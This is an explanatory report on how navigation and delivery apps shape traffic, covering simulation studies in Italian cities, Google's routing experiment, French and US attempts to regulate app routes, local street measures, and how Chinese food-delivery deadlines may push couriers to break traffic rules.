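Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, identified another way high adoption can do harm. Their model has two routes, each with a limit on how many cars it can take in. If most drivers use an app and follow it closely, they can all head for the route that looks faster until it cannot admit any more cars. A queue then builds up at its entrance, even though the two routes together have room for everybody.

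*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modelled the morning rush in five cities, using travel patterns from billions of mobile phone records. In the model, a central system chose routes, giving more or less weight to the total travel time of all drivers. A moderate weight was enough to reduce travel time significantly.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

These studies used different cities, data and assumptions about what an app does, so their results are hard to compare. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Nature Communications, 2026), Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues ran the same test on several real services in three Italian cities. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-routing modes, the last of which balances travel time against fuel use. They had to leave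 out Waze, Apple Maps and Google's own eco-routing because these had no public interface for such requests.

To work out where people drive, the researchers divided each city into squares of one square kilometre and counted trips between squares in GPS records from private cars. They then simulated the busiest hour of the morning, second by second, including queues at junctions and traffic lights. They raised the share of drivers using an app from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran each step ten times, choosing the app users at random each time. Drivers without an app took roughly the fastest route, with random errors. The researchers ran the full set of simulations twice, once for light traffic and once for traffic close to congestion.

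The study's two main measures are CO2 per vehicle and *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one car uses. In heavy traffic, route diversity rose by about 1% or less at low adoption, then fell once adoption passed a threshold between about 25% and 50%.

| City | Route diversity at full adoption | CO2 at full adoption, light traffic | CO2 in heavy traffic | Share of CO2 on large roads, from no adoption to full |
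|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | down 11.8–14.3% | down 2.2–5.0% | lowest at 70–80% adoption; the benefit then shrinks | 17.6% → 36.3% |
| Milan | down 3.8–6.9% | down 6.6–11.1% | at full adoption, down 19–22% with Google Maps and TomTom, 9% with Bing Maps and Mapbox | 9.9% → 26.4% |
| Rome | down 9.7–14.3% | from down 3.7% to up 2.4% | lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; four of the six raise emissions at high adoption | 26.0% → 33.7% |

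In Rome's heavy traffic, emissions were higher than in a city with no apps by up to 9.1% with Bing Maps, 4.6% with Mapbox, 2.2% with Google Maps and 0.5% with TomTom's fastest routes. The apps did well in Milan. Cornacchia and colleagues link the difference to where the roads had spare space. The services sent drivers in Milan to several large roads that had been lightly used. In Rome they sent drivers to a few roads that were already busy. In Florence, sending drivers to one moderately used main road cut emissions until that road filled up.

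Eco-routing followed much the same pattern as the other services. A route that burns less fuel for one car may burn more once thousands of cars take it. In Rome, eco-routing did somewhat better than most services, since emissions were lowest at 70% adoption and it was not among the four services that ended up raising them.

The researchers also tried an artificial grid of identical streets to see what causes the effect. When all cars had the same start and destination, apps reduced route diversity, but emissions kept falling as adoption rose. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first at shared junctions, emissions levelled off instead, as they had in the real cities.

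The simulation has some weak points. It calculates every car's emissions as if it were a petrol car built to the Euro 4 standard. The data for Florence came from only 1,184 vehicles, compared with 15,997 for Milan. Traffic in the model does not affect the routes that the services recommend. Cornacchia and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low, because services and drivers would keep reinforcing each other's choices. The estimates could also be too high, since a service that detects congestion on a road it often recommends can start recommending another.

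### Why apps can fill both main roads and lanes

In all three cities, higher adoption moved traffic towards motorways and major arterials. These roads make up about 6% of the network but accounted for between a quarter and just over a third of the emissions at full adoption. This shift seems to contradict Hall Lane, the I-210 simulation and the 90 cases of trouble in residential areas that Schade and colleagues collected from news reports.

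Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large road. In the Berkeley model, drivers moved from a motorway to arterials. In the Italian study, both are classed as high-capacity roads, so the same shift would not count as a move to smaller roads. Neither result is much evidence about traffic on a lane with a dozen residents.

The studies also make opposite assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Berkeley model, these drivers mostly stay on the motorway, so apps can only move them onto other roads. The Italian model scatters them across the network by multiplying each segment's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing their routes. Apps then bring them back to the large roads. Cornacchia and colleagues got consistent results with upper limits of 3 and 7, but every version scatters drivers without apps to some degree. If real drivers without apps mostly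 follow direction signs along main roads, as Cabannes describes, the Italian model overstates how much traffic was on small streets to begin with. The actual shift towards large roads would then be smaller, and might reverse.

The Italian study deliberately excludes crashes and closures. The researchers requested routes for future dates so that the services would rely on typical traffic rather than live conditions. A simulation of typical mornings cannot reproduce a day like the one when a crash on the interstate filled Hall Lane with traffic. It should still capture the lane's ordinary rush-hour traffic, so the exclusion explains only part of the difference.

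City-wide totals can also hide a large increase in traffic on a single street. Suppose a city has 100 residential streets with 200 cars a day on each. Apps then cut traffic to 150 cars on 99 of them and raise it to 1,100 on the last. Total residential traffic falls by about a fifth, but the last street has more than five times as many cars as before. Route diversity would not change, because every street still has at least one car.

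The effects of navigation services also depend on the place. Many Italian cities bar outside drivers from some central streets, and the services already account for those limits. Suburban Connecticut has few such restrictions. Earlier studies cited by Cornacchia and colleagues found that apps moved traffic from highways to local streets, parks and tourist sites.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, since apps may take traffic off most small streets on a normal day and still overwhelm a few, especially when a motorway is blocked. Nobody knows how often this happens, because no one has published traffic counts for every small street in a city with and without app advice. The Italian researchers suggest using their method to look for extra traffic near schools and hospitals, which would be a useful start if they also included crashes and represented drivers without apps more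 realistically.

Moving traffic to main roads also harms the people who live near them. Cornacchia and colleagues warn that more noise and pollution along these roads could widen social inequality, since the neighbourhoods beside them are often on the edge of the city. A penalty on local streets would bring still more cars to these neighbourhoods.

### Google's ten-city experiment

Google has since tested a version of Bayen's proposal on real roads. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) summarise the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and the full study appeared in Nature Cities as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. Bayen and Cabannes were among Arora and Kreidieh's collaborators.

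In each of ten large American cities, Google picked about 100 road segments that were regularly congested or very busy at peak times. On some days the routing system penalized these segments, so it preferred other routes with similar travel times and types of road. On the remaining days it worked as usual. The experiment ran for six months and changed the recommended route on under 2% of the trips Google observed.

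Switching a whole city between versions avoided the weakness of an ordinary A/B test, because everyone in the city, including people who did not use Google Maps, experienced the changed traffic on one day and the normal traffic on another.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5–1.0%. These are medians, averaged across the cities. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks. On a stretch that normally takes ten minutes, a 2% increase in speed saves about 12 seconds, and a 0.35% increase saves about 2 seconds. Few drivers would notice, but Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the fuel savings could add up to thousands of tons of CO2-equivalent per city each year.

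In effect, Google added a small marginal-cost toll to its route search without charging drivers. Cornacchia and colleagues had argued that navigation services cannot reach the system optimum because they cannot force drivers to follow a route or predict whether they will. The experiment does not refute this, since it measured an improvement, not how far traffic remained from the optimum. It does show that a company can improve traffic by changing very few trips, without its competitors' cooperation.

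Some of the gains might not last, because faster roads may lead some people to drive more often or at busier times. A comparison of alternating days would largely miss this because such habits take longer to change. The comparison could also understate the effect if some drivers learned a new route on a treatment day and kept using it the next day, a control day.

The requirement that alternative routes have similar types of road matters most to residents. If Google's types resemble the planners' road classes, the system should not have moved cars from a motorway to a lane. But the rule applied only to the experiment's diversions, so if the normal algorithm was already sending drivers down a lane, nothing in the design would have stopped it.

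In Atlanta, the changed routes moved cars from the central highway onto a larger number of road segments, mostly around the edge of the area. Each of these gained less traffic than the busiest segments lost. This is efficient for drivers, because a few more cars hardly slow an uncrowded road, but people who live along those roads get more passing traffic. Arora and Kreidieh say that the gains "benefit all road users". They report results for speed, travel time, fuel and emissions, but not for residential streets, crashes or noise, and they do not mention consulting the cities.

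## Laws and street changes meant to alter the routes apps suggest

Google alone decided which roads to penalise in its ten-city experiment. France tried to give local authorities a say through decree 2022-1119 of August 2022, which let them mark roads as unsuitable for heavy through traffic and required navigation services to take the marks into account. A court annulled the decree about a year later. Elsewhere, towns have changed their streets so that apps estimate longer travel times for short cuts and are less likely to suggest them.

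### How the French decree was meant to work

France already had a similar rule on paper. In 2018 Janvier, a member of the National Assembly, asked the transport minister about quiet districts that Waze had filled with cars (*Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*). The minister replied that a 2015 EU regulation required traffic-information services to take account of the authorities' traffic plans. But the services needed those plans in a digital form that their software could read, and France had not yet built the database. Connecticut's diversion plan is not in such a form either.

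In August 2021 a new French law imposed duties directly on navigation services. *Procédure pour modifier les itinéraires des assistants de navigation (GPS)*, a minister's answer to another deputy, Bazin, lists them. The services must show low-emission zones, rank routes by environmental impact and include every restriction on lorries. They must also not encourage "massive use" of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic. The 2022 decree supplied the details. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022) summarises only the part on emissions.

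The authority that regulates traffic on a road, which in a town is usually the mayor, could classify the road as "secondary" if it was not intended for heavy through traffic. The classification had to fit the area's mobility plan, if there was one. It would then go into BD TOPO, the national map database run by the mapping agency IGN, which was preparing an online tool for local authorities to edit the data themselves. Navigation services would have to take the classifications into account continuously.

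BD TOPO already grades roads by importance. Level 3 roads link towns within a *département*, level 4 roads join villages to nearby hamlets, and level 5 roads give access within a municipality. These grades describe what a road connects, whereas the new mark would have recorded a decision about how much traffic the road ought to carry. Each stretch of road would have had a yes or no, which an app could use in a route search by adding a penalty to every marked stretch.

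A single database would also have saved mayors a good deal of work. According to Bazin's question, they had to contact each digital map maker separately, through a complex procedure, and their requests could fail. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* (2023) reports that 2.2 million people in France used Google Maps every day in 2022, 1.3 million used Waze and 1.2 million used Apple's maps. If a mayor had persuaded only one of these companies, the other apps' users would have stayed on the same route.

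### A duty to try

The decree's wording was softer than the law's. Another deputy, Potier, quotes its central sentence in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*. Under that sentence, the services "s'efforcent" (endeavour) to propose a route that avoids massive use of secondary roads, so a company that tried and failed could still comply.

The word "massive" is also a problem because it describes the total traffic on a road, while each company can count only the cars it sends there. If three services each send 200 cars an hour down a village street, none of them may consider its own share massive. A fixed penalty on marked roads would not require companies to count cars.

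The duty also did not apply during certain events on the main network. The minister's answer to Potier lists closures, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic measures and weather that affects the road surface or visibility, but not ordinary congestion. The decree would have covered Hall Lane during the regular 4 p.m. queue but not on the day a crash blocked the interstate, the reverse of Connecticut's diversion plan.

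The exemption is reasonable because traffic from a closed motorway has to go somewhere, but it removes the protection on the days when a small street is likely to get the most cars. It also makes the rule harder to apply to routes computed in real time, because a service would have to determine whether a queue came from an accident or from too many commuters, and a queue can last for hours after the wreck has been cleared.

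Neither minister mentioned a penalty in their answer for services that ignored the marks. The plan for lorries was somewhat firmer. The transport ministry was building a second database, DiaLog, where authorities could enter lorry restrictions. Authorities might eventually be able to check which restrictions the services had adopted and report any that were missing, after a waiting period the ministry had not yet set.

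### After the annulment

Pujol (2026), in *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*, reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree at the request of Coyote, a French company that sells driver-alert and navigation services. In summarising the decree, Pujol mentions the display of environmental impact and a duty to offer a motorway route driven 20 km/h slower, but not secondary roads. The annulment left the 2021 law in place, because the Conseil d'État cannot strike down an act of parliament, but it removed the decree's procedure for marking a road and obliging services to read the mark.

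Few authorities can have used that procedure while it was in force. IGN (2022) noted in December that the decree could not work properly without a national reference database for roads. The answer to Potier, published in October 2023, still described entering secondary roads in BD TOPO as a future step and did not mention the annulment. There appears to be no public count of the roads marked, no evidence that Google, Waze or Apple read the marks, and no study of the effect on traffic. Potier complained in May 2023 that apps were still sending lorries through villages, but his complaint is weak evidence about whether the marks would have worked, because the system for distributing them was not ready.

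The technical side of the project has outlasted the decree. IGN (2025) describes an online workspace where authorities can report changes to the map or edit the data directly, and IGN now publishes changes to BD TOPO weekly. A navigation company could choose to use this data.

A later French draft, the Ministère du partenariat avec les territoires' *Arrêté définissant les caractéristiques des données et des informations sur les infrastructures*, specifies how authorities should describe roads to digital services, including width, gradient and permanent access restrictions. It classifies roads by use into only three categories: motorways, designated main traffic routes and roads in the international "E" network. A town can record a lorry ban in this format, but the three categories give it no way to indicate that a street is open to everyone but unsuitable for large numbers of cars.

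The other draft, the Ministère du partenariat avec les territoires' 2024 *Décret relatif aux conditions d’application de l’article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, would let local transport authorities request anonymised records from the companies, derived from the time, position and speed of individual trips. These records could show how many drivers go through a village only to get past a queue, if each trip can still be traced from one end of the village to the other after anonymisation. The draft's stated purpose is to promote alternatives to driving alone, and it places no limits on the routes that apps suggest.

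### Connecticut's bill and Waze for Cities

Mitch Bolinsky's bill in Connecticut, HB 5071, was blunter than the French decree. As quoted in Communications of the ACM, it would have prohibited navigation companies from proposing routes that "detour heavy motor vehicle traffic from commuter routes onto local roads". The quoted wording doesn't soften the ban with "endeavour" or exempt accidents, which are the main reason Hall Lane needed help.

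But the phrase could mean either traffic made up of heavy vehicles or a heavy flow of ordinary ones. On the first reading, an app would need to know whether its user was driving a lorry, and the ban would not have covered most of the 600 drivers sent down Hall Lane. On the second, the ban would run into the same difficulty as "massive use" in France. The sentence also doesn't specify which roads count as local or how a company would find out. The bill died in 2025, so nobody had to settle these points.

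Waze for Cities, formerly the Connected Citizens Program, is a voluntary program in which public agencies tell Waze about closures, roadworks, events and new signs, and get data on speeds, accidents and potholes in return. Waze also relies on volunteers to edit its map and grade each road as a freeway, major highway, minor highway, primary street or street. Waze uses these grades to calculate routes, so changing a road's grade can change the routes it suggests. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a 2019 report on urban congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that the grades differ from the official French ones, and that Waze does not distinguish a street leading to a school or hospital from any other urban street.

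In Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people beside a huge wholesale food market, traffic jammed a crossroads every morning. The mayor contacted Christophe Lautier, a volunteer who manages Waze's partnerships in France. They found that the map gave some streets the wrong grade because it did not properly account for a new bypass. Six months after they began working together, a town councillor reported that some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw none.

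The mayor's office in Trémuson, a Breton town of fewer than 2,200 people near a busy expressway, tried without success to contact several app companies about traffic in the town centre. Even a town with a contact at Waze needs somebody to keep the information up to date, and the Rungis councillor said that small towns rarely have the staff to do this.

The exchange seems to work best when a town reports a fact, such as a new bypass or a closed road. A town that wants fewer cars on an open street is asking Waze to change its objective, and the company reportedly refused such a request for Baxter Street in Los Angeles.

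Apps could also give drivers more information without changing the route search. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers who surveyed 90 news articles about navigation apps suggested that an app could warn users when a route would disrupt the end of the school day or cause noise late at night. Some drivers might then spend a few more minutes on the motorway. Such warnings would need the same data about schools and streets as a penalty would, and would also depend on drivers' goodwill.

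### Turn bans and planters

A city can change the road network an app searches instead of negotiating over the app's objective. Wirtschafter's *Driving apps like Waze are creating new traffic problems* describes how Noe Veloso, principal transportation engineer for Fremont, California, typed common commuter trips into Google Maps to see where it sent people. One suggested route left the motorway, wound through residential neighbourhoods and rejoined it. The city then banned turns that such routes depended on.

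A turn ban removes the connection between two segments in a route search. No time saving can outweigh it, so unlike a fixed penalty, it still works when traffic is heavy. But the app has to have the ban in its data. Fremont reported one of its new signs through the Waze exchange, and Waze soon stopped sending drivers that way. Google Maps took more than three months to register the same sign, despite repeated notes from city staff and although Google owns both services. Meanwhile, Google Maps users kept arriving at the junction, and when Wirtschafter visited, a driver ignored the sign and turned. Veloso hoped the bans would keep cars on the motorway, but the report gives no counts showing where they went.

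Berkeley put giant flowerpots in junctions to slow cars down. Nobody has to report the change to the apps, because drivers' phones record the lower speeds, which raise the predicted travel time for the street. Berkeley researcher Jane Macfarlane says such streets are then "not as interesting to the app".

Many French towns have tried to get the same result by lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. Matthieu Casanova, who has edited Waze's map since 2010, told AlgorithmWatch that in his experience the app finds the fastest route using the speeds people actually drive, not the legal limits. If he is right, a lower limit affects the routes only if drivers obey it. A resident of Bromley in London pointed out to City Monitor that relying on measured speeds can also make matters worse, because when drivers speed along an empty street, the app records a shorter journey time and sends more drivers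 there.

A lower speed limit adds little time even when everyone obeys it. One kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 120 seconds at 30 km/h. The extra 48 seconds would cancel the benefit of a short cut that saves half a minute, but cancelling a saving of 4 minutes would take 5 kilometres of slower road. This is consistent with what happened in Trémuson, where drivers kept coming whenever the expressway slowed, even though the town had already paid for traffic-calming measures.

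Like Newtown's one-way sign, planters and low speed limits affect everybody, delaying residents, delivery drivers and perhaps ambulances on every trip. But they also make the street safer even for people who have never used a navigation app, which no change to a route search can do.

### Streets closed to through traffic

British low-traffic neighbourhoods, which spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, restrict motor traffic on some streets, often with bollards or planters. Residents, visitors and emergency services can still drive to any address by certain streets, but through traffic falls sharply, according to City Monitor. A well-placed bollard solves the problem of routing people by purpose, which Ismaeel Babur considered very hard for an app, because drivers can still reach any house on the street from one end but can't drive through. The app only has to delete one connection from its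 map to account for the bollard.

City Monitor links the need for such schemes to navigation apps. Between 2009 and 2019, traffic on London's minor roads grew from 6.6 to 10.4 billion vehicle miles a year, while traffic on its motorways and main roads hardly changed. The timing fits, but online shopping and app-based taxis also grew in those years. The Bromley resident estimates that a quarter of the traffic she sees is cabs.

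In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a small borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during the morning and evening rush hours. It did this by ordinance, without bollards. Local shopkeepers complained that the signs kept customers away. That August a state judge struck down the ordinances because the borough had not obtained the state transport department's approval.

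The judge's reason was narrower than the usual objection to such closures, which is that public roads belong to everyone. That objection is stronger against Leonia's rule than against a bollard, which blocks residents and non-residents alike. Leonia's rule treated drivers differently depending on where they lived, so two people could make the same trip along the same street and only one would be breaking the law. A navigation app would struggle to apply the rule exactly, because its map has data on roads, not drivers. The nearest equivalent is to allow only trips that start or end on the street, which would also have let customers reach the shops.

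### False accident reports

Some American residents tried to change Waze's data rather than the street by reporting accidents that had not happened. City Monitor says that this kept through traffic away but does not say for how long. The effect is unlikely to last, because Waze also measures speed from its users' phones. Once a few users drive through without delay, those measurements contradict the report. Residents would have to keep inventing accidents, and Waze could learn to distrust their accounts.

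In 2020 a German artist manipulated Google Maps' speed data by pulling 99 smartphones along a street in a handcart. The app showed a traffic jam because the phones were moving slowly. Misleading speed data is harder to contradict, at least on an empty street, but the effect lasts only while someone keeps pulling the cart.

False reports also harm people outside the dispute, because they make reports of real crashes less credible. Answering Janvier, the French minister praised users' reports for helping police and road crews reach incidents sooner.

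### Lorries that ignore the rules

Drivers may ignore a ban even when navigation apps include it. Chevilly, a French town of 2,000 people, has banned lorries from its centre since 1982, yet dozens pass through every day and night to avoid the A10 toll motorway, according to Duplessy (2025), in *Nuisances causées par le transit illégal de poids lourds dans les communes*. The ban is older than any navigation app, and these drivers break it to save money, so better map data would do little to stop them.

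Enforcement is weak too. In 2025 a minister told Joncour, in *Traversée illégale de poids lourds en périphérie urbaine*, that the usual maximum fine for breaking a lorry ban is 150 euros, with no points on the driver's licence. The penalty is heavier if the ban cites a danger posed by the vehicles. In April 2026 the government confirmed to Sabatou, in *Passage de poids lourds en infraction avec les arrêtés municipaux*, that except on weakened bridges, police cannot use camera footage alone to fine lorries for breaking a town's weight limit, so an officer has to stop them.

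### Traffic in the next town

Suppose drivers can avoid a queue on the main road by cutting through any of three villages, saving 4, 3 or 2 minutes respectively. If the first village closes its street, the apps send everyone through the second. Each driver loses only a minute, and the second village gets all the traffic that the first one had. If the second village closes its street too, the traffic moves to the third. Drivers return to the main road only when all three villages have closed their streets.

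The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some French municipalities worry about doing this to their neighbours. The hauliers' federation, FNTR, makes a similar complaint in *Le transport routier et la logistique, un enjeu au coeur des municipalités*. It objects that towns ban lorries without coordinating with the surrounding area, and that in some *départements* safe alternative routes are hard to identify because there is no overall plan.

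There is some reason to prefer that traffic use main roads. British research cited by City Monitor found that, per mile driven, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones. That figure is an average across many kinds of street, and it does not include the noise and exhaust that people beside main roads put up with.

A national register like the one planned in France could protect all three villages at once, which none of them can do alone. It would also give every mayor a reason to mark as many streets as possible, since the residents who benefit vote in the town and most of the delayed drivers do not. The decree's only visible check on this was the requirement to follow the local mobility plan, where one existed.

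## Delivery-time targets and the safety of food couriers in China

When a food-delivery app sets too short a deadline, much of the harm falls on the courier, and the rest on pedestrians and other road users. China has more than 10 million delivery couriers, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), and they typically ride electric bikes or scooters. For years the two dominant platforms were Meituan and Ele.me, which now operates as Taobao Flash Sale. Critics suspect that the platforms' software learned delivery times from couriers who broke traffic rules, then used those times to set deadlines for everyone.

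### How Meituan assigns orders

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for Meituan, describe the company's dispatching system in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*. The system handles more than 60 million orders a day. Every 30 seconds it collects the new orders in a city and plans a route for each courier who might take one. It then scores each pairing of courier and order on how late the meal would arrive and how far the courier would have to travel for it, and searches for the set of assignments with the best total score. It has to do all this in less than 10 seconds because the couriers keep moving.

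Couriers often carry several orders at once, sometimes five at the lunchtime peak. Five orders mean ten stops, which a courier could make in 113,400 sequences, even when collecting each meal before delivering it. The route planner builds a reasonable sequence, then tries moving late stops earlier and early stops later. Meituan's engineers first wrote the planner's objective by hand, using distance and lateness. To make planned routes match the ones couriers actually take, they later replaced it with an objective learned from couriers' past routes, using the same general method Google uses to score roads.

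The weight on each goal changes during the day. The system compares current performance with a target and sets

new weight = γ × (shortfall from the target) + (1 − γ) × (old weight),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If punctuality falls below its target at noon, it counts for more in the next round of assignments. The targets come from past performance plus an offset that managers choose, so they can tighten as performance improves.

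Liang and colleagues write that couriers want decent wages "in a safe and stable environment", but none of the scores they describe counts traffic violations or accidents. What the system did measure improved between 2019 and 2022. The average time from order to delivery fell by 21%, and the distance a courier travelled per order fell from about 2 km to 1.5 km. Half a kilometre takes two minutes at 15 km/h, so assigning orders better can shorten deliveries without couriers riding faster.

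### Deadlines and penalties

Meituan explained how it sets delivery deadlines in September 2021, as reported in Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). The company makes four estimates and uses the longest. A machine-learning model produces one from the details of the order and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times" and bases them on the city's geography and traffic, on how long each step of a delivery typically takes, and on distance. If the model predicts 31 minutes and the protection times are 33, 34 and 36, the courier gets 36 minutes.

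Much of what outsiders know about the penalties comes from an investigation that the Chinese monthly 人物 (Renwu, "People") published in September 2020. It was based on six months of research and interviews with about 30 couriers, and Chuang (2020) published a full English translation. Gig couriers, who choose their own orders, lost half the fee if they were even a minute late. Full-time couriers worked for local stations, which usually had to keep late orders to 3% or less. The lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked removal from the platform.

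Bonuses added to the pressure. One Meituan gig courier described a weekly bonus of 220 yuan for delivering 200 orders, at least 97% of them on time. He could deliver six of the 200 late, but a seventh late order would cost him the bonus.

Meanwhile, the deadlines got shorter. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019. A courier in Shanghai said he rode against traffic on almost every order, which saved him about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders a day if he obeyed the rules.

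### A shrinking allowance

The suspected feedback loop starts with a courier who expects to be late. To avoid the penalty, he speeds, runs a red light or rides against traffic. The app records a short delivery time but not how he achieved it. The company then trains its prediction model on that record along with millions of others, and the model predicts a shorter time for the next similar order. The next courier gets a tighter deadline and has more reason to break the rules.

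This would be Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Past delivery times are a reasonable measure of how long a delivery takes until the company uses them to set deadlines.

This example uses invented numbers for a 3 km delivery. Collecting the food, parking and waiting for lifts take 24 minutes. A courier who obeys the rules averages 15 km/h, so he rides for 12 minutes and finishes in 36. He aims to finish 4 minutes before the deadline because one slow lift could make him late. The system sets each new allowance at the last recorded time plus 2 minutes. Nobody can average more than 30 km/h, so the delivery takes at least 30 minutes.

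| Round | Allowance, no floor | Riding speed | Allowance, 36-minute floor | Riding speed | Allowance, 40-minute floor | Riding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min | 15 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h |
| 2 | 38 min | 18 km/h | 38 min | 18 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h |
| 3 | 36 min | 22.5 km/h | 36 min | 22.5 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h |
| 4 | 34 min | 30 km/h | 36 min | 22.5 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h |
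| 5 | 32 min | 30 km/h | 36 min | 22.5 km/h | 40 min | 15 km/h |

Without a minimum, the time allowed for a delivery settles at 32 minutes, four less than a lawful delivery takes. A 36-minute minimum stops the decline at the lawful time, but couriers still hurry because they want spare time in case the lift is slow. The 40-minute minimum includes that spare time, so nobody has to speed.

The allowance shrinks only because couriers leave themselves a 4-minute reserve and the system adds back only 2 minutes. If the system added back 4, the allowance would stay at 40 minutes.

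The company could also delete rule-breaking trips from its data. If a few couriers still rode lawfully and took 36 minutes, the allowance would stay at 38. That is better than 32 but short of the 40 minutes couriers need to ride lawfully with a reserve. The company would also have to spot the violations, and in location data a courier who ran a red light can look much like one who arrived on green.

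### Evidence for the loop

Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) addressed public concern that traffic violations kept shortening estimated delivery times in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a member of the city's legislature. The reply says that platforms have now removed from the algorithm's samples any orders that involved violations or took an obviously short time. This implies that the data had included such orders, but it doesn't show how much they had shortened anyone's deadline.

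Meituan's route planner learns from the routes couriers take, so unless someone filters the data, it can learn illegal short cuts as easily as legal ones. A courier in Guizhou showed Renwu a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation told him to ride against traffic for nearly 2 km. The app may simply have been giving him walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. A video blogger who tried the job found that it gave her walking directions and calculated the delivery time from the shortest route. A deadline based on such a route would be too short even if no courier had ever broken a rule.

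The station manager's figures could also mean that managers chose to shorten the delivery times. He said that Meituan had sent out "speed up" notices three times. Cuts of 15 minutes one year and 7 the next look more like managers' decisions than a model's gradual drift, though managers may have based those decisions on data from couriers who were speeding.

Meituan's account differs from the critics'. In its reply to Renwu, reported in 阿思達克's *美團(03690.HK)推五措施改進配送系統*, the company accepted that the people behind the system had to solve its problems, but the report does not mention Meituan admitting to a loop. The 2024 paper credits the dispatch system with the faster deliveries. If the deadline is always the longest of four estimates, a drop in the learned estimate alone cannot push it below the other three. How well this protects couriers depends on where the protection times come from. One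 of them uses the typical length of each step, including the ride. If Meituan calculates those lengths from couriers' records, that protection time will shrink too.

### What the accident figures can show

Renwu took its casualty figures from city traffic police. In Shanghai, a food courier was killed or injured every 2.5 days on average in the first half of 2017. Shenzhen had 12 courier casualties in three months of that year. In seven months of 2018, police in Chengdu recorded nearly 10,000 violations by couriers, 196 accidents and 155 casualties.

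Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents in Shanghai in 2017, in which 9 people died and 134 were injured. That is also about one casualty every two and a half days, but the total covers parcel couriers as well as food couriers and may include people they hit. Renwu's figure for Shanghai may therefore cover more people than its description suggests.

These numbers show that the work was dangerous. They are weaker evidence for Renwu's claim that shorter deadlines caused a steep rise in accidents, because each city's figure covers only one period and is not adjusted for the number of deliveries. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied couriers since 2017, told the magazine that shrinking deadlines were certainly the most important cause. Her view deserves some weight because it is based on contact with nearly a hundred couriers,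 but interviews cannot measure how much of the increase came from deadlines.

### Piece rates and the growing number of couriers

Couriers earn a fee per delivery, so they would have a reason to hurry even without deadlines. Renwu reported that Ele.me paid 5 yuan per order to couriers with fewer than 500 orders a month, 5.5 yuan from 500 to 800 and 6 yuan from 800 to 1,000. If the higher rate applies to the whole month's orders, a courier who goes from 790 orders to 810 raises his pay from 4,345 to 4,860 yuan, or about 26 yuan for each extra order.

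In a survey of 2,569 Shanghai residents reported by 新民晚报 (2025), 58.6% blamed couriers' violations on poor safety awareness and 46.0% blamed the design of the platforms' rules. These opinions do not settle which cause matters more, because residents can see a courier run a red light but not whether he was avoiding a fine or trying to fit in another order. The survey also found that 46.4% of respondents urge the courier to hurry when an order is late.

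The accounting scholar 黃 (2020), in *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, names the growing number of couriers as one reason deadlines got shorter, though he considers the learning algorithm more important. With more couriers, one is more likely to be near the restaurant, so the meal arrives sooner at the same riding speed. Growth also raises the number of accidents, even if each trip is as safe as before. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of Meituan couriers increased by 32% and the company's daily orders in peak season doubled. If the risk per order had stayed constant, accidents would have doubled too.

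Removing the lateness penalty while leaving piece rates in place would help to separate the two pressures. Meituan eventually did something close to this.

### Extra minutes and official guidelines, 2020–2022

Soon after Renwu's article appeared, Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another 5 or 10 minutes. Critics said this passed the company's responsibility on to its customers. The deadline also stayed the same for couriers whose customers did not press the button. Meituan promised couriers 8 minutes of flexibility on each order, longer deadlines in bad weather and a better way to appeal.

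In July 2021 seven government departments issued a guideline saying that platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers and should relax deadlines appropriately, according to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021). TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) notes that the guideline was not legally binding until regulations put it into effect. The provision on algorithms is also hard to enforce, because a company can always name a stricter setting that it chose not to use.

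Meituan responded that September by disclosing its four estimates. It also said it was working on allowing extra time for unusual delays and showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Caixin noted that neither change clearly dealt with unsafe routes.

More than a year later, 文 (2022), a reporter for China's Legal Daily, watched a courier in Beijing deliver four lunchtime orders with a 50-minute limit. Collecting the food took him 12 minutes, including a 4-minute wait for an order that was not ready. He ran two red lights, rode against traffic three times and repeatedly exceeded 50 km/h. He said a late order would cost him more than it paid. He met the deadline, so a log of times alone would have recorded the trip as a success. The report follows only one courier, so it does not show how common such riding is.

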